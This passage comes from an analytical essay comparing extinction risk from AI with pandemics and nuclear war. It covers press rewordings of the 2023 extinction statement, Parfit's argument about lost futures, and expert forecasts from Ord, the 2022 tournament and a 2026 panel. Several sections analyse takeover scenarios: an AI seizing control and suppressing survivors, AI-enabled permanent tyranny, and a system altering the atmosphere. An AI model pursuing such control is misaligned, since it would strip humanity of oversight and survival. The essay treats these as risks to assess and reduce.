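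Krueger now ranks the danger from AI higher than "alongside" suggests. In his parliamentary testimony, he said that AI should be every nation's "number one foreign policy priority". In the title of a January essay (Krueger, 2026), he calls mitigating the risk of extinction "an overriding priority", because other efforts at resilience would be meaningless if humanity died out. These remarks do not show what he thought in 2023, however. He may have wanted a stronger sentence then and settled for one that hundreds of others would sign.

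### How the press reworded it

Several news organisations turned the recommendation into a claim that the risks are equal. Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, omits the recommendation and compares AI only with nuclear war. Fortune (2023) wrote that experts were warning of "threats to humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". This wording presents the risks as equal and also suggests that all three threaten human survival, whereas the original uses the word "extinction" only for the AI risk.

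The headline of Zahn (2023), an ABC News report, is "AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction' like pandemics and nuclear war". This could mean that AI is a serious danger, as the other two are, or that all three could cause extinction. Readers who take it the second way will think the signatories said pandemics could cause extinction, which they never did.

Roose stayed closer to the text. His opening sentence said industry leaders warned that AI might one day pose an existential threat and that people should consider it a societal risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war. By using "should", he kept some of the recommendation, but "on a par" still adds the idea that the risks are equal. He presumably meant the phrase in its everyday sense, not in Chang's technical sense, in which two things on a par are *not* equal.

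Other outlets kept the emphasis on priority. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported a call for extreme AI risks "to be taken as seriously as nuclear war". This wording adds a claim of equal priority that the original statement doesn't make, but it doesn't claim that the risks are equally large. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) asked whether AI is an existential threat "along the lines of nuclear war and pandemics", and answered that, according to the statement, "it should be treated as such". That answer is about how to treat AI, although the question was about what kind of threat it is. Equal treatment doesn't imply equal size, since a government could treat two dangers alike because it doesn't know which is larger.

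Two of the most prominent headlines left out the comparison. Schneier noted that the *New York Times* and the BBC both led with the risk of extinction. Someone who saw only those headlines would have learned that experts feared extinction, but not that they had called for action.

### Is the sentence too vague?

The sentence was brief enough that Schneier and Yudkowsky could both sign it, although Schneier denied that AI could cause extinction and Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence almost certainly would. Critics can reasonably ask how much the signatures show if people with such different views signed. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticised it for lacking technical nuance. A journalist at Fortune (2023) pointed this out and doubted that the 22-word sentence was any more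 nuanced.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to the statement's vagueness about causes and timing. They called "risks from AI" ambiguous and said it suggests an AI system acting on its own, when people misusing AI are likely to cause such harms much earlier. They also argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. COVID-19 was still spreading in May 2023, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an immediate threat, so they asked whether extinction from AI was "equally pressing". They believed most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off and to require a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, the harms AI was already causing should come first.

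The sentence contains no date, so people who expected the danger within five years and people who expected it in fifty could both sign. Opinions about timing have changed since 2023. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervened. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The argument from urgency is much weaker for anyone who accepts these forecasts. The other part of the objection does not depend on timing. Lazar and his co-authors suspected that the industry leaders who signed would gain power from the regulations they proposed.

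The organisers answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that a short text can establish a shared concern without shared estimates. If they had added that the risk was at least 10%, everyone with a lower estimate would have had to refuse to sign, including people who considered even a 1% chance of extinction intolerable. The brevity seems to have helped, since Fortune noted that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one.

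This reply works for the purpose in the preamble, because the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, showed researchers that it was respectable to worry about extinction. It works less well for anyone who wants evidence about the size of the risk. A signature shows at most that the person thought the risk was large enough to be worth reducing. Schneier's case shows that even this is not certain, although he is only one of several hundred signatories and his mistake may be unusual. The organisers could have learned more by asking every signatory for the probability of extinction from AI by a fixed date, and for the same figure for nuclear war and pandemics.

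Polls confirm that agreement with the sentence reveals little about people's estimates. When Elsey and Moss asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. In April 2023, an earlier poll by the same organisation offered verbal options instead, and about 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". If opinion changed little between April and June, at least a quarter of Americans agreed with the statement while considering extinction from AI not at all likely, since the 59% who agreed and the 66% who chose that option add up to 125%. The difference between the April result and the median of 15% also suggests that answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

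In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people whether they agreed with the sentence and, separately, how probable they thought extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was. They surveyed people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026, and matched the answers that 89 of them gave before and after it. Beforehand, 93% agreed with the sentence and 43% gave a probability below 40%, so at least 36% did both. After the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but agreement rose only from 93% to 96%. When nearly everyone agrees with the sentence, the agreement rate can hardly reflect a change in how large people think the risk is.

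These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their views are not typical. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The probability question also covered disempowerment and was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, while the sentence covers only extinction and has no such condition.

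### Later open letters

The best-known open letter of 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, mentions neither pandemics nor nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, published it in October. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The text appears in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

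The change probably reflects the texts' different purposes. In 2023 the organisers wanted people to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, and naming two familiar ones helped to convey how seriously. The 2025 signatories demanded a prohibition, and for that it mattered more to state the conditions for lifting it than to compare the danger with others. A specific demand also excludes people who share the concern but disagree with the remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, called the 2023 text "a very good sentence" and stressed that it did not call for a pause. He thought the pause letter had weakened the 2023 text's impact, because opponents could accuse anyone who worried about advanced AI of wanting to stop development at once.

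*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) also has a different emphasis. Its publishers describe it as a declaration for keeping humans in charge of AI, an aim people can support whether or not they think AI could kill everyone. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

On 16 July 2026, more than twelve winners of the Nobel Prize put their names to the *Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that the scientists and religious leaders at the accompanying Vatican meeting warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" that was eroding human control over existential decisions, and that they urged world leaders to halt both arms races. They were concerned with how the two dangers interact rather than whether they are the same size. AI could make nuclear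 war more likely even if AI by itself were a much smaller risk.

The Center for AI Safety has kept the wording of its 2023 comparison, but the page's title has changed from *Statement on AI Risk* to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The new title includes "extinction", the word that Schneier overlooked.

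## How should the death of everyone be weighed against the death of many?

People who stress the word "extinction" usually think it would be far worse than a disaster with survivors. The number of deaths doesn't explain why, since extinction today would kill about 8 billion people and a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion. The best-known argument that extinction would still be far worse comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

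### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. The 99% war is worse than peace, and the 100% war is worse still. He then asks which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would say the first, between peace and the 99% war. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". His argument runs as follows:

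1. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still lie ahead.
2. The survivors of a 99% war could continue that history. After a 100% war, nobody could.
3. The second difference is therefore the lives of the last 1% of people plus the whole of future history.
4. Future history is worth far more than the lives of 99% of the people alive at one time.
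5. So the second difference is far greater than the first.

Parfit compares the possible length of civilization to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

He expected two very different groups to accept step 4. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would accept it because of all the happy lives that extinction would prevent. The other group sees little value in a sum of happiness and cares instead about science, art and progress towards a just world. It would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

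A scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a rough idea of how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. That is over a million times the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war. Rendall quotes an estimate of about the same size in a paper on the badness of extinction.

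### From extinction to lost potential

Parfit argues that the last 80 million deaths matter much less than the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. If so, an event that destroyed humanity's future in some other way would be nearly as bad as extinction, even if it killed few people.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* distinguishes "endurable" risks, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from "terminal" ones. For one person, a terminal outcome could be death, permanent severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison. An existential risk is both terminal and global. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, groups extinction with permanent collapse and permanent dystopia because each locks humanity into a bad set of futures. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Precipice* (2020), he described humanity's potential as the set of all futures people could still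 bring about. Extinction reduces the set to one future, and a permanent collapse or dystopia leaves only a few poor ones.

A disaster that makes recovery doubtful is harder to classify. Suppose a war leaves the survivors with a 50% chance of rebuilding. Humanity has kept its potential in one sense, because the best futures are still possible, but half of the future's expected value is lost. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Expected value is more useful for comparing the sizes of risks, because it counts a reduced chance of recovery as a partial loss.

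### How the chance of recovery changes the ranking

Risks A and B, the invented examples from earlier, show how much depends on recovery. A is a 4% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people, and B is a 0.4% chance of one that kills all 8 billion. Let F be the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, and let r be the chance that the smaller disaster also prevents recovery, so that those future lives are lost too. If every life counts equally, the expected losses are:

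A: 0.04 × (800 million + r × F) = 32 million + 0.04 × r × F

B: 0.004 × (8 billion + F) = 32 million + 0.004 × F

For someone who counts only people alive now, F is zero and the risks are equal at 32 million. For someone who gives future generations any weight and is sure humanity would recover from the smaller disaster, B is greater. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, B is over a million times greater.

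When future generations dominate the comparison, A and B are equal again if r, the chance that the smaller disaster prevents recovery, is 10%, because 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. If r is only 1%, B is about ten times as large as A. If r is 50%, A is about five times as large as B. Two people who both care a great deal about future generations can therefore rank the risks in opposite orders because they disagree about how well survivors would cope.

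The same reasoning applies to pandemics and AI. The imaginary forecaster from the discussion of curves gave pandemics a 5% chance of killing over a billion people and AI a 1% chance of causing extinction. If the loss of future generations matters far more than the immediate deaths, AI is the greater risk for this forecaster unless such a pandemic has at least a 20% chance of preventing recovery.

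Parfit's own conclusion also depends on r, the chance that a war killing 99% of people ends civilization for good. The difference between peace and that war includes r × F, and the difference between that war and one that kills everyone includes (1 − r) × F. At r = 10%, the second difference is still about nine times the first, but above 50% the first is greater.

### Would survivors recover?

The main historical evidence for recovery is the Black Death, which did not cause civilization to collapse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord says it may have killed one in ten people worldwide, so civilization's survival is reassuring about disasters the size of A. But medieval Europeans mostly grew their own food, while most people today depend on electricity, fuel and long supply chains, so a modern society might cope worse.

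There are no such precedents for a full nuclear war. Ord guesses that humanity would survive one but says this is not clear, and survival is only the first step towards recovery. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is generally sceptical of arguments from the far future, goes further in *High Risk, Low Reward*, writing that people probably would rebuild civilization after a war that killed 99% of them. Nobody can test these judgements. A weakened world would also be less able to deal with the next threat, so r should include the chance that a second disaster prevents recovery.

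A pandemic would leave farms, machines and libraries intact, which should make rebuilding easier than after a nuclear war. A natural pandemic would also be very unlikely to kill everyone. An engineered pathogen might kill a larger share of people, but isolated communities might still escape it.

Some AI scenarios seem to allow no recovery because the cause of the disaster would still be there afterwards. Soot from a nuclear war eventually falls out of the atmosphere, and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. An AI system that had taken control of the world could continue to act against the survivors and stop them from rebuilding. It might also take the land and energy they needed without intending harm. This argument applies only if the system is capable enough to keep control and continues to pursue goals incompatible with human recovery. If someone used AI to attack a power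 grid, for example, people could repair the grid.

Human extinction caused by AI might not mean that everything of value would be lost, either. Ord said in an interview that he would count digital beings as humanity's heirs if they could fulfil the potential that people have now, but not if their existence had little value. Someone who shares this view needs to know what the AI systems would do with the future, as well as whether humans would survive.

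### Catastrophes whose effects never fade

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that every generation counts equally but doubt that the population would recover from a smaller catastrophe, in the sense of returning to the level it would otherwise have reached. A society could rebuild its cities and universities and still remain permanently smaller than it would have been.

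In one of three standard economic models of fertility, social norms determine how many children people have. If half the population dies, every later generation is half as large as it would have been, even if the population goes on growing. In another, the Malthusian model, limited natural resources hold the population down. After a disaster, the survivors have more land each, so they have more children until the population returns to its old limit.

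In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh having children against other uses of their money and time. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so parents can afford more children but also give up more income by looking after them. With the figures Alexandrie and Eden chose, a disaster that killed less than about 13% of people would reduce the population by a smaller percentage in the long run than it did at first, while a deadlier one would reduce it by a larger percentage. One that killed 35% would permanently reduce the population by over 80%. Alexandrie and Eden use this example only to show that such a result is possible.

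Their argument about nuclear war relies less on particular figures. Suppose a war kills half the people and destroys half the buildings and machines. Each survivor then has as much equipment to work with as before, so wages are unchanged and people have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population therefore stays at half the size it would have been, and the war prevents half of all future lives.

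On this view, a war that kills 99% of people destroys 99% of the future. The difference between peace and that war is 99 times the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, so most people would be right, and Parfit wrong, about which difference is greater, even if every future life counts. A would destroy 10% of the future. Its expected loss would be the same as if it had a 10% chance of preventing recovery, so it would tie with B again.

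These models describe decisions families make over decades, but Parfit's argument concerns as much as a billion years. Over that long a period, the population might reach some limit on land or energy, and a smaller starting population would then make little difference. Alexandrie and Eden mention two ways such limits could return: evolution could favour people who want large families, or economic growth driven by AI could use up the available resources. However, people in most rich and middle-income countries now have too few children to replace themselves. The models also matter less to Parfit's second group, because half as many people might still reach the same level in science and art, only later.

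The Effective Altruism Forum member who summarised the chapter objects that preparing for pandemics reduces the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together, so governments rarely have to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a smaller disaster. This weakens the case for treating any one level of severity as special, whether extinction or the death of a third of humanity.

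### Does it matter if people never exist?

Many people reject step 4 of Parfit's argument because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody is worse off for never having existed. Extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. The 100% war is therefore only slightly worse than the 99% war, and A and B tie.

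In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit tests this view with the case of a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. None of them was alive when the technician made his choice, but it seems odd to say that this excuses him. A person-affecting view can handle this case, because the same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, and they would have escaped the harm.

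A person-affecting view has more trouble when a choice also affects who is born. Suppose a government picks a cheap energy policy that gradually changes where people live and whom they marry. Centuries later, the policy causes a catastrophe that kills many people, none of whom would have existed without the policy. If their lives were still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view implies that choosing it could not be wrong. In a recorded talk, Parfit called such implications clearly false. He defended what he called the No-Difference view, on which the deaths are just as bad as they would be if the same people would have existed whichever policy was chosen.

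This is a strong objection to ignoring harm to future people, but it doesn't prove that we should regret it if they never exist. Someone can hold that if people are going to exist, their lives should go well, and still see no reason to ensure that they exist. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that solved all the problems he had raised about future people.

A moderate position is that creating a happy life has some value, but much less than saving one. Even if a future life counts for only a thousandth as much as a present one, the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's scenario would outweigh the 8 billion people alive today by more than a thousand to one. A person-affecting view therefore has to give new lives almost no weight to avoid Parfit's conclusion.

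Another way to avoid it is to care about the average quality of life rather than the total, so that more lives of the same quality add nothing. In reply, Parfit imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile. French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France, so all other nations die out. The French are slightly worse off than they would have been, but they were the best-off people in the world, so the average across all future lives goes up. On the average view, the disease has made the world better, which Parfit thinks is absurd.

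One can think extinction is very bad without settling these puzzles. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still mean billions of premature deaths. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord adds reasons that don't rely on counting future lives. He describes civilization as an inheritance from thousands of generations, which the living have a duty to pass on, and suggests that Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books found his case incomplete because it doesn't fully explain why humanity's later disappearance should matter to people alive now.

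The reply about premature deaths leaves A and B tied, since it concerns only the living. Ord's other reasons favour B if humanity would recover from A, but they don't determine by how much.

### How much future is there to lose?

Some people think that future lives matter, but less the later they come. Economists call this pure time preference. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future counts only as much as 100 undiscounted years. If 8 billion people live in each century, B would then be only about twice as large as A, assuming full recovery from A.

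Ord objects that such a rate has strange consequences. Someone's older brother would matter more than their younger brother, even if the two had equally long and happy lives. An event 10,000 years from now would matter about 21,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years from now, and hardly anyone believes that. He accepts other reasons for discounting, such as money being more useful when people receive it earlier, but these reasons don't make a later life less important.

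Thorstad grants that future lives count fully and asks how many of them we should expect. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, q, of going extinct in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q

If q is 20%, close to what some people who worry about extinction believe, the future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 if q is 0.1%. With 8 billion people in each century and q at 20%, extinction now would prevent 32 billion future lives. B would then be five times as large as A, rather than a million times.

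The same model implies that preventing extinction is less valuable than it seems. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Their chance of surviving the century rises by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v because it secures this century and an expected four more. The gain is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk starts at 2% and falls to 1.8%, survival is worth 50v but its chance rises by only 0.2 points, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

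The future again has great value if the risk is high now but will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, but only 0.1v if the danger lasts 50 centuries. He argues by analogy that someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend has good reason to concentrate on survival, while someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

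Ord thinks we live in such a period. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk of extinction from them is less than 1 in 1,000 per century, and he hopes that humanity will become wise enough to control the dangers it has added. Thorstad finds little support for this hope, since future technology may be more dangerous than today's. He doesn't address the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This omission matters a lot when comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, because an AI system powerful enough to manage those risks might also be the greatest danger.

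In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk of losing them by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for that many people to live. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of only one or two in a million per century, and nobody alive today can control the risk in the distant future. Preventing one catastrophe also saves fewer lives than it appears to, because people who escape an engineered pandemic, for example, may still die in a nuclear war.

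The best reply is that Thorstad's low values depend on confidence that the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives in Bostrom's scenario. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng believes that Nicholas Stern's assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the future in Thorstad's model would be worth about 100 centuries instead of about ten.

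These replies make it hard to dismiss the far future, but they also let small probabilities of enormous numbers outweigh everything else. Even Ord said that arguments from numbers such as 10³⁰ future people had always struck him as "a bit like a trick", though he couldn't find the faulty step.

### Losses that death tolls miss

A worldwide tyranny that killed nobody would not appear on a graph of deaths, but a 0.4% chance of a permanent one could take away as much of the future as B does. A tyranny that ended would take away far less. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, a tyranny lasting a thousand years would take up 0.1% of that time. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. A world government that used AI to detect and suppress all opposition might face none of these threats, which is why some people think AI makes permanent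 tyranny possible for the first time. It is unclear whether any government could last for a million years.

Lasting suffering could be even worse than extinction. Parfit imagines a world in which tyrants make most people suffer so much that their lives are worse than not existing. If such a world lasted, the future would have negative value. Suppose its value were minus half of F, the value of a good future. The loss would then be 1.5 times F. Even if the suffering killed nobody, a 0.3% chance of it would be a greater risk than B's 0.4% chance of extinction.

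The possibility of a terrible future makes extinction less bad in expectation, since extinction would prevent that future too. Ord said in an interview that he would be much less concerned about existential risk if history seemed to be heading somewhere dreary. He is optimistic because life expectancy has more than doubled in 200 years, nearly everyone can now read, and far fewer people live in extreme poverty. But these are all improvements in human lives, and someone who also counts the suffering of animals on factory farms may be less sure that the world has been getting better.

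## What probabilities have experts given, and can they be set side by side?

Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the probability of extinction from how often it has happened. Instead, they have asked people to judge how likely extinction and lesser catastrophes are. But they have asked different people about different events over different periods, so many of the resulting figures can't be compared directly.

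### The Oxford survey and Ord's table

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the full results of the informal survey at the Oxford conference. Participants guessed the chance that, before 2100, each of several threats would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone.

Which of the threats discussed here ranks highest depends on the number of deaths. For a million deaths, natural pandemics had the highest median estimate, at 60%, compared with 30% for nuclear war and 10% for superintelligent AI. For a billion deaths, nuclear war and engineered pandemics tied for highest at 10%, and AI and natural pandemics were each at 5%. For extinction, AI ranked highest at 5%, followed by engineered pandemics (2%), nuclear war (1%) and natural pandemics (0.05%).

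The AI figure is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill the rest.

Even within this one survey, the events differ slightly. For AI and nuclear war, participants estimated total deaths up to 2100, but for pandemics they estimated only the deaths in the single biggest outbreak. Two nuclear wars that killed 600 million people each would therefore pass the threshold of a billion, but two such pandemics would not. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

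Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) is probably the most widely quoted set of estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. On these figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

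Ord warned that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If we take that factor as a limit, his estimates run from about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. The ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap, so his table gives only weak grounds for ranking one above the other, but the ranges for AI and nuclear war are far apart.

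A researcher who posts as MichaelA argues in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that a margin of error of a factor of 3 is surprisingly precise for this subject, and that even the right order of magnitude may be unknown. Even so, Ord's estimates would have to be ten times too high for AI and ten times too low for nuclear war for the two risks to be equal.

MichaelA also asks what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, but also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very capable ones. If his 1 in 10 covers only a system seizing control, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

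### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect estimates for all the main threats from many people at once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the tournament.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead.

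Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team spent about six months writing definitions. In earlier work, he said, "AI risk" had meant anything from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. The organisers settled on two events, catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe had to kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, and a fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors counted as extinction.

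Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage.

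Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize for it, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the others' forecasts. They also paid for persuasive explanations, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

The organisers kept the worst pandemics out of the main tournament because they feared participants would write down dangerous ideas about how to cause one. They asked about pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. According to Williams, who summarised the biological results with the institute, only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The tournament's figures for pandemics were therefore less carefully considered than those for AI and nuclear war.

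The superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for natural pathogens.

### AI and nuclear war change places

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. In 2008, the Oxford participants thought AI half as likely as nuclear war to kill a billion people, but five times as likely to cause extinction. The ratios almost match, although the Oxford estimates for extinction were about 13 times as high as the superforecasters'.

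These superforecasters therefore rank the dangers of AI and nuclear war in opposite orders for the two events. The exceedance curve for nuclear war starts above the curve for AI and ends below it.

Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe also gives a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. The estimate is about 1 in 54 for nuclear war (0.074% divided by 4%) and about 1 in 6 for AI (0.38% divided by 2.13%). It is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

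The participants' written reasons help explain the gap. In its summary of the nuclear forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants thought it very hard for a nuclear war to kill everyone, because the warring powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and would have no reason to attack Arctic settlements or remote Pacific islands. Participants disagreed mainly about nuclear winter. Some expected one even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one.

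Participants raised the same difficulty about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, quotes a team that saw no reason for an AI system to search every small island and jungle village for survivors. But others argued that a system might treat all humans as a threat, or might change the whole planet for its own purposes. One team imagined a system that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would affect people on remote islands too.

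Which of the two threats ranks higher also depends on the date. The table gives the superforecasters' medians for the tournament's three dates.

| Event | Threat | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Nuclear war | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

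Superforecasters judged extinction from nuclear war ten times as likely as extinction from AI by 2030, but extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from nuclear war by 2050. Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, whereas most superforecasters thought an AI system able to kill everyone was still decades away.

The experts' figures by 2100 show no such reversal. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war an 8% chance and a 0.55% chance. AI's figure is therefore 1.5 times as high for catastrophe and more than five times as high for extinction. But the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear experts, so part of the gap may come from AI experts being more pessimistic people. The superforecasters' medians are better for comparing the threats, because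 the same 88 people judged both.

The seven biorisk experts gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens combined, higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%. This appears to conflict with Williams's statement that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear risk. With only seven biorisk experts, one or two different answers could have changed the order.

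Superforecasters and Ord roughly agree that nuclear war is ten or more times as likely as natural causes such as asteroids to end humanity. But Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to do so, while the superforecasters' median estimates make it five times as likely. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between the risks, though not on their absolute size, therefore fits the first comparison but not the second.

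### The 2026 panel

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the main results.

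The organisers kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but asked for forecasts under particular assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe that AI directly causes:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
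|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% with rapid progress. The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

If AI accounts for two-thirds of the danger, it is twice as large a risk as all other causes combined, including nuclear war and pandemics, but with slow progress those other causes together are more than twice as large a risk as AI. The institute published no separate figures for nuclear war or pandemics, so we can't tell whether AI would still be a larger risk than either one if progress were slow.

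Part of the disagreement was about which catastrophes to count under AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other threats as large dangers in their own right. If an AI system gave false warning of an attack and a nuclear war followed, the first group would be more likely than the second to count the deaths under AI.

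The difference between the panel's 2% to 10% and the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The panel's figures depend on an assumption about AI progress, while the 2022 figure had no condition attached. The panel also draws on a different and broader group that includes economists and policy specialists. The assumption about progress can matter a great deal. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070.

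### The estimates in one table

The figures below are medians, except Ord's, which are his own best estimates. A dash means the source gives no figure for that threat.

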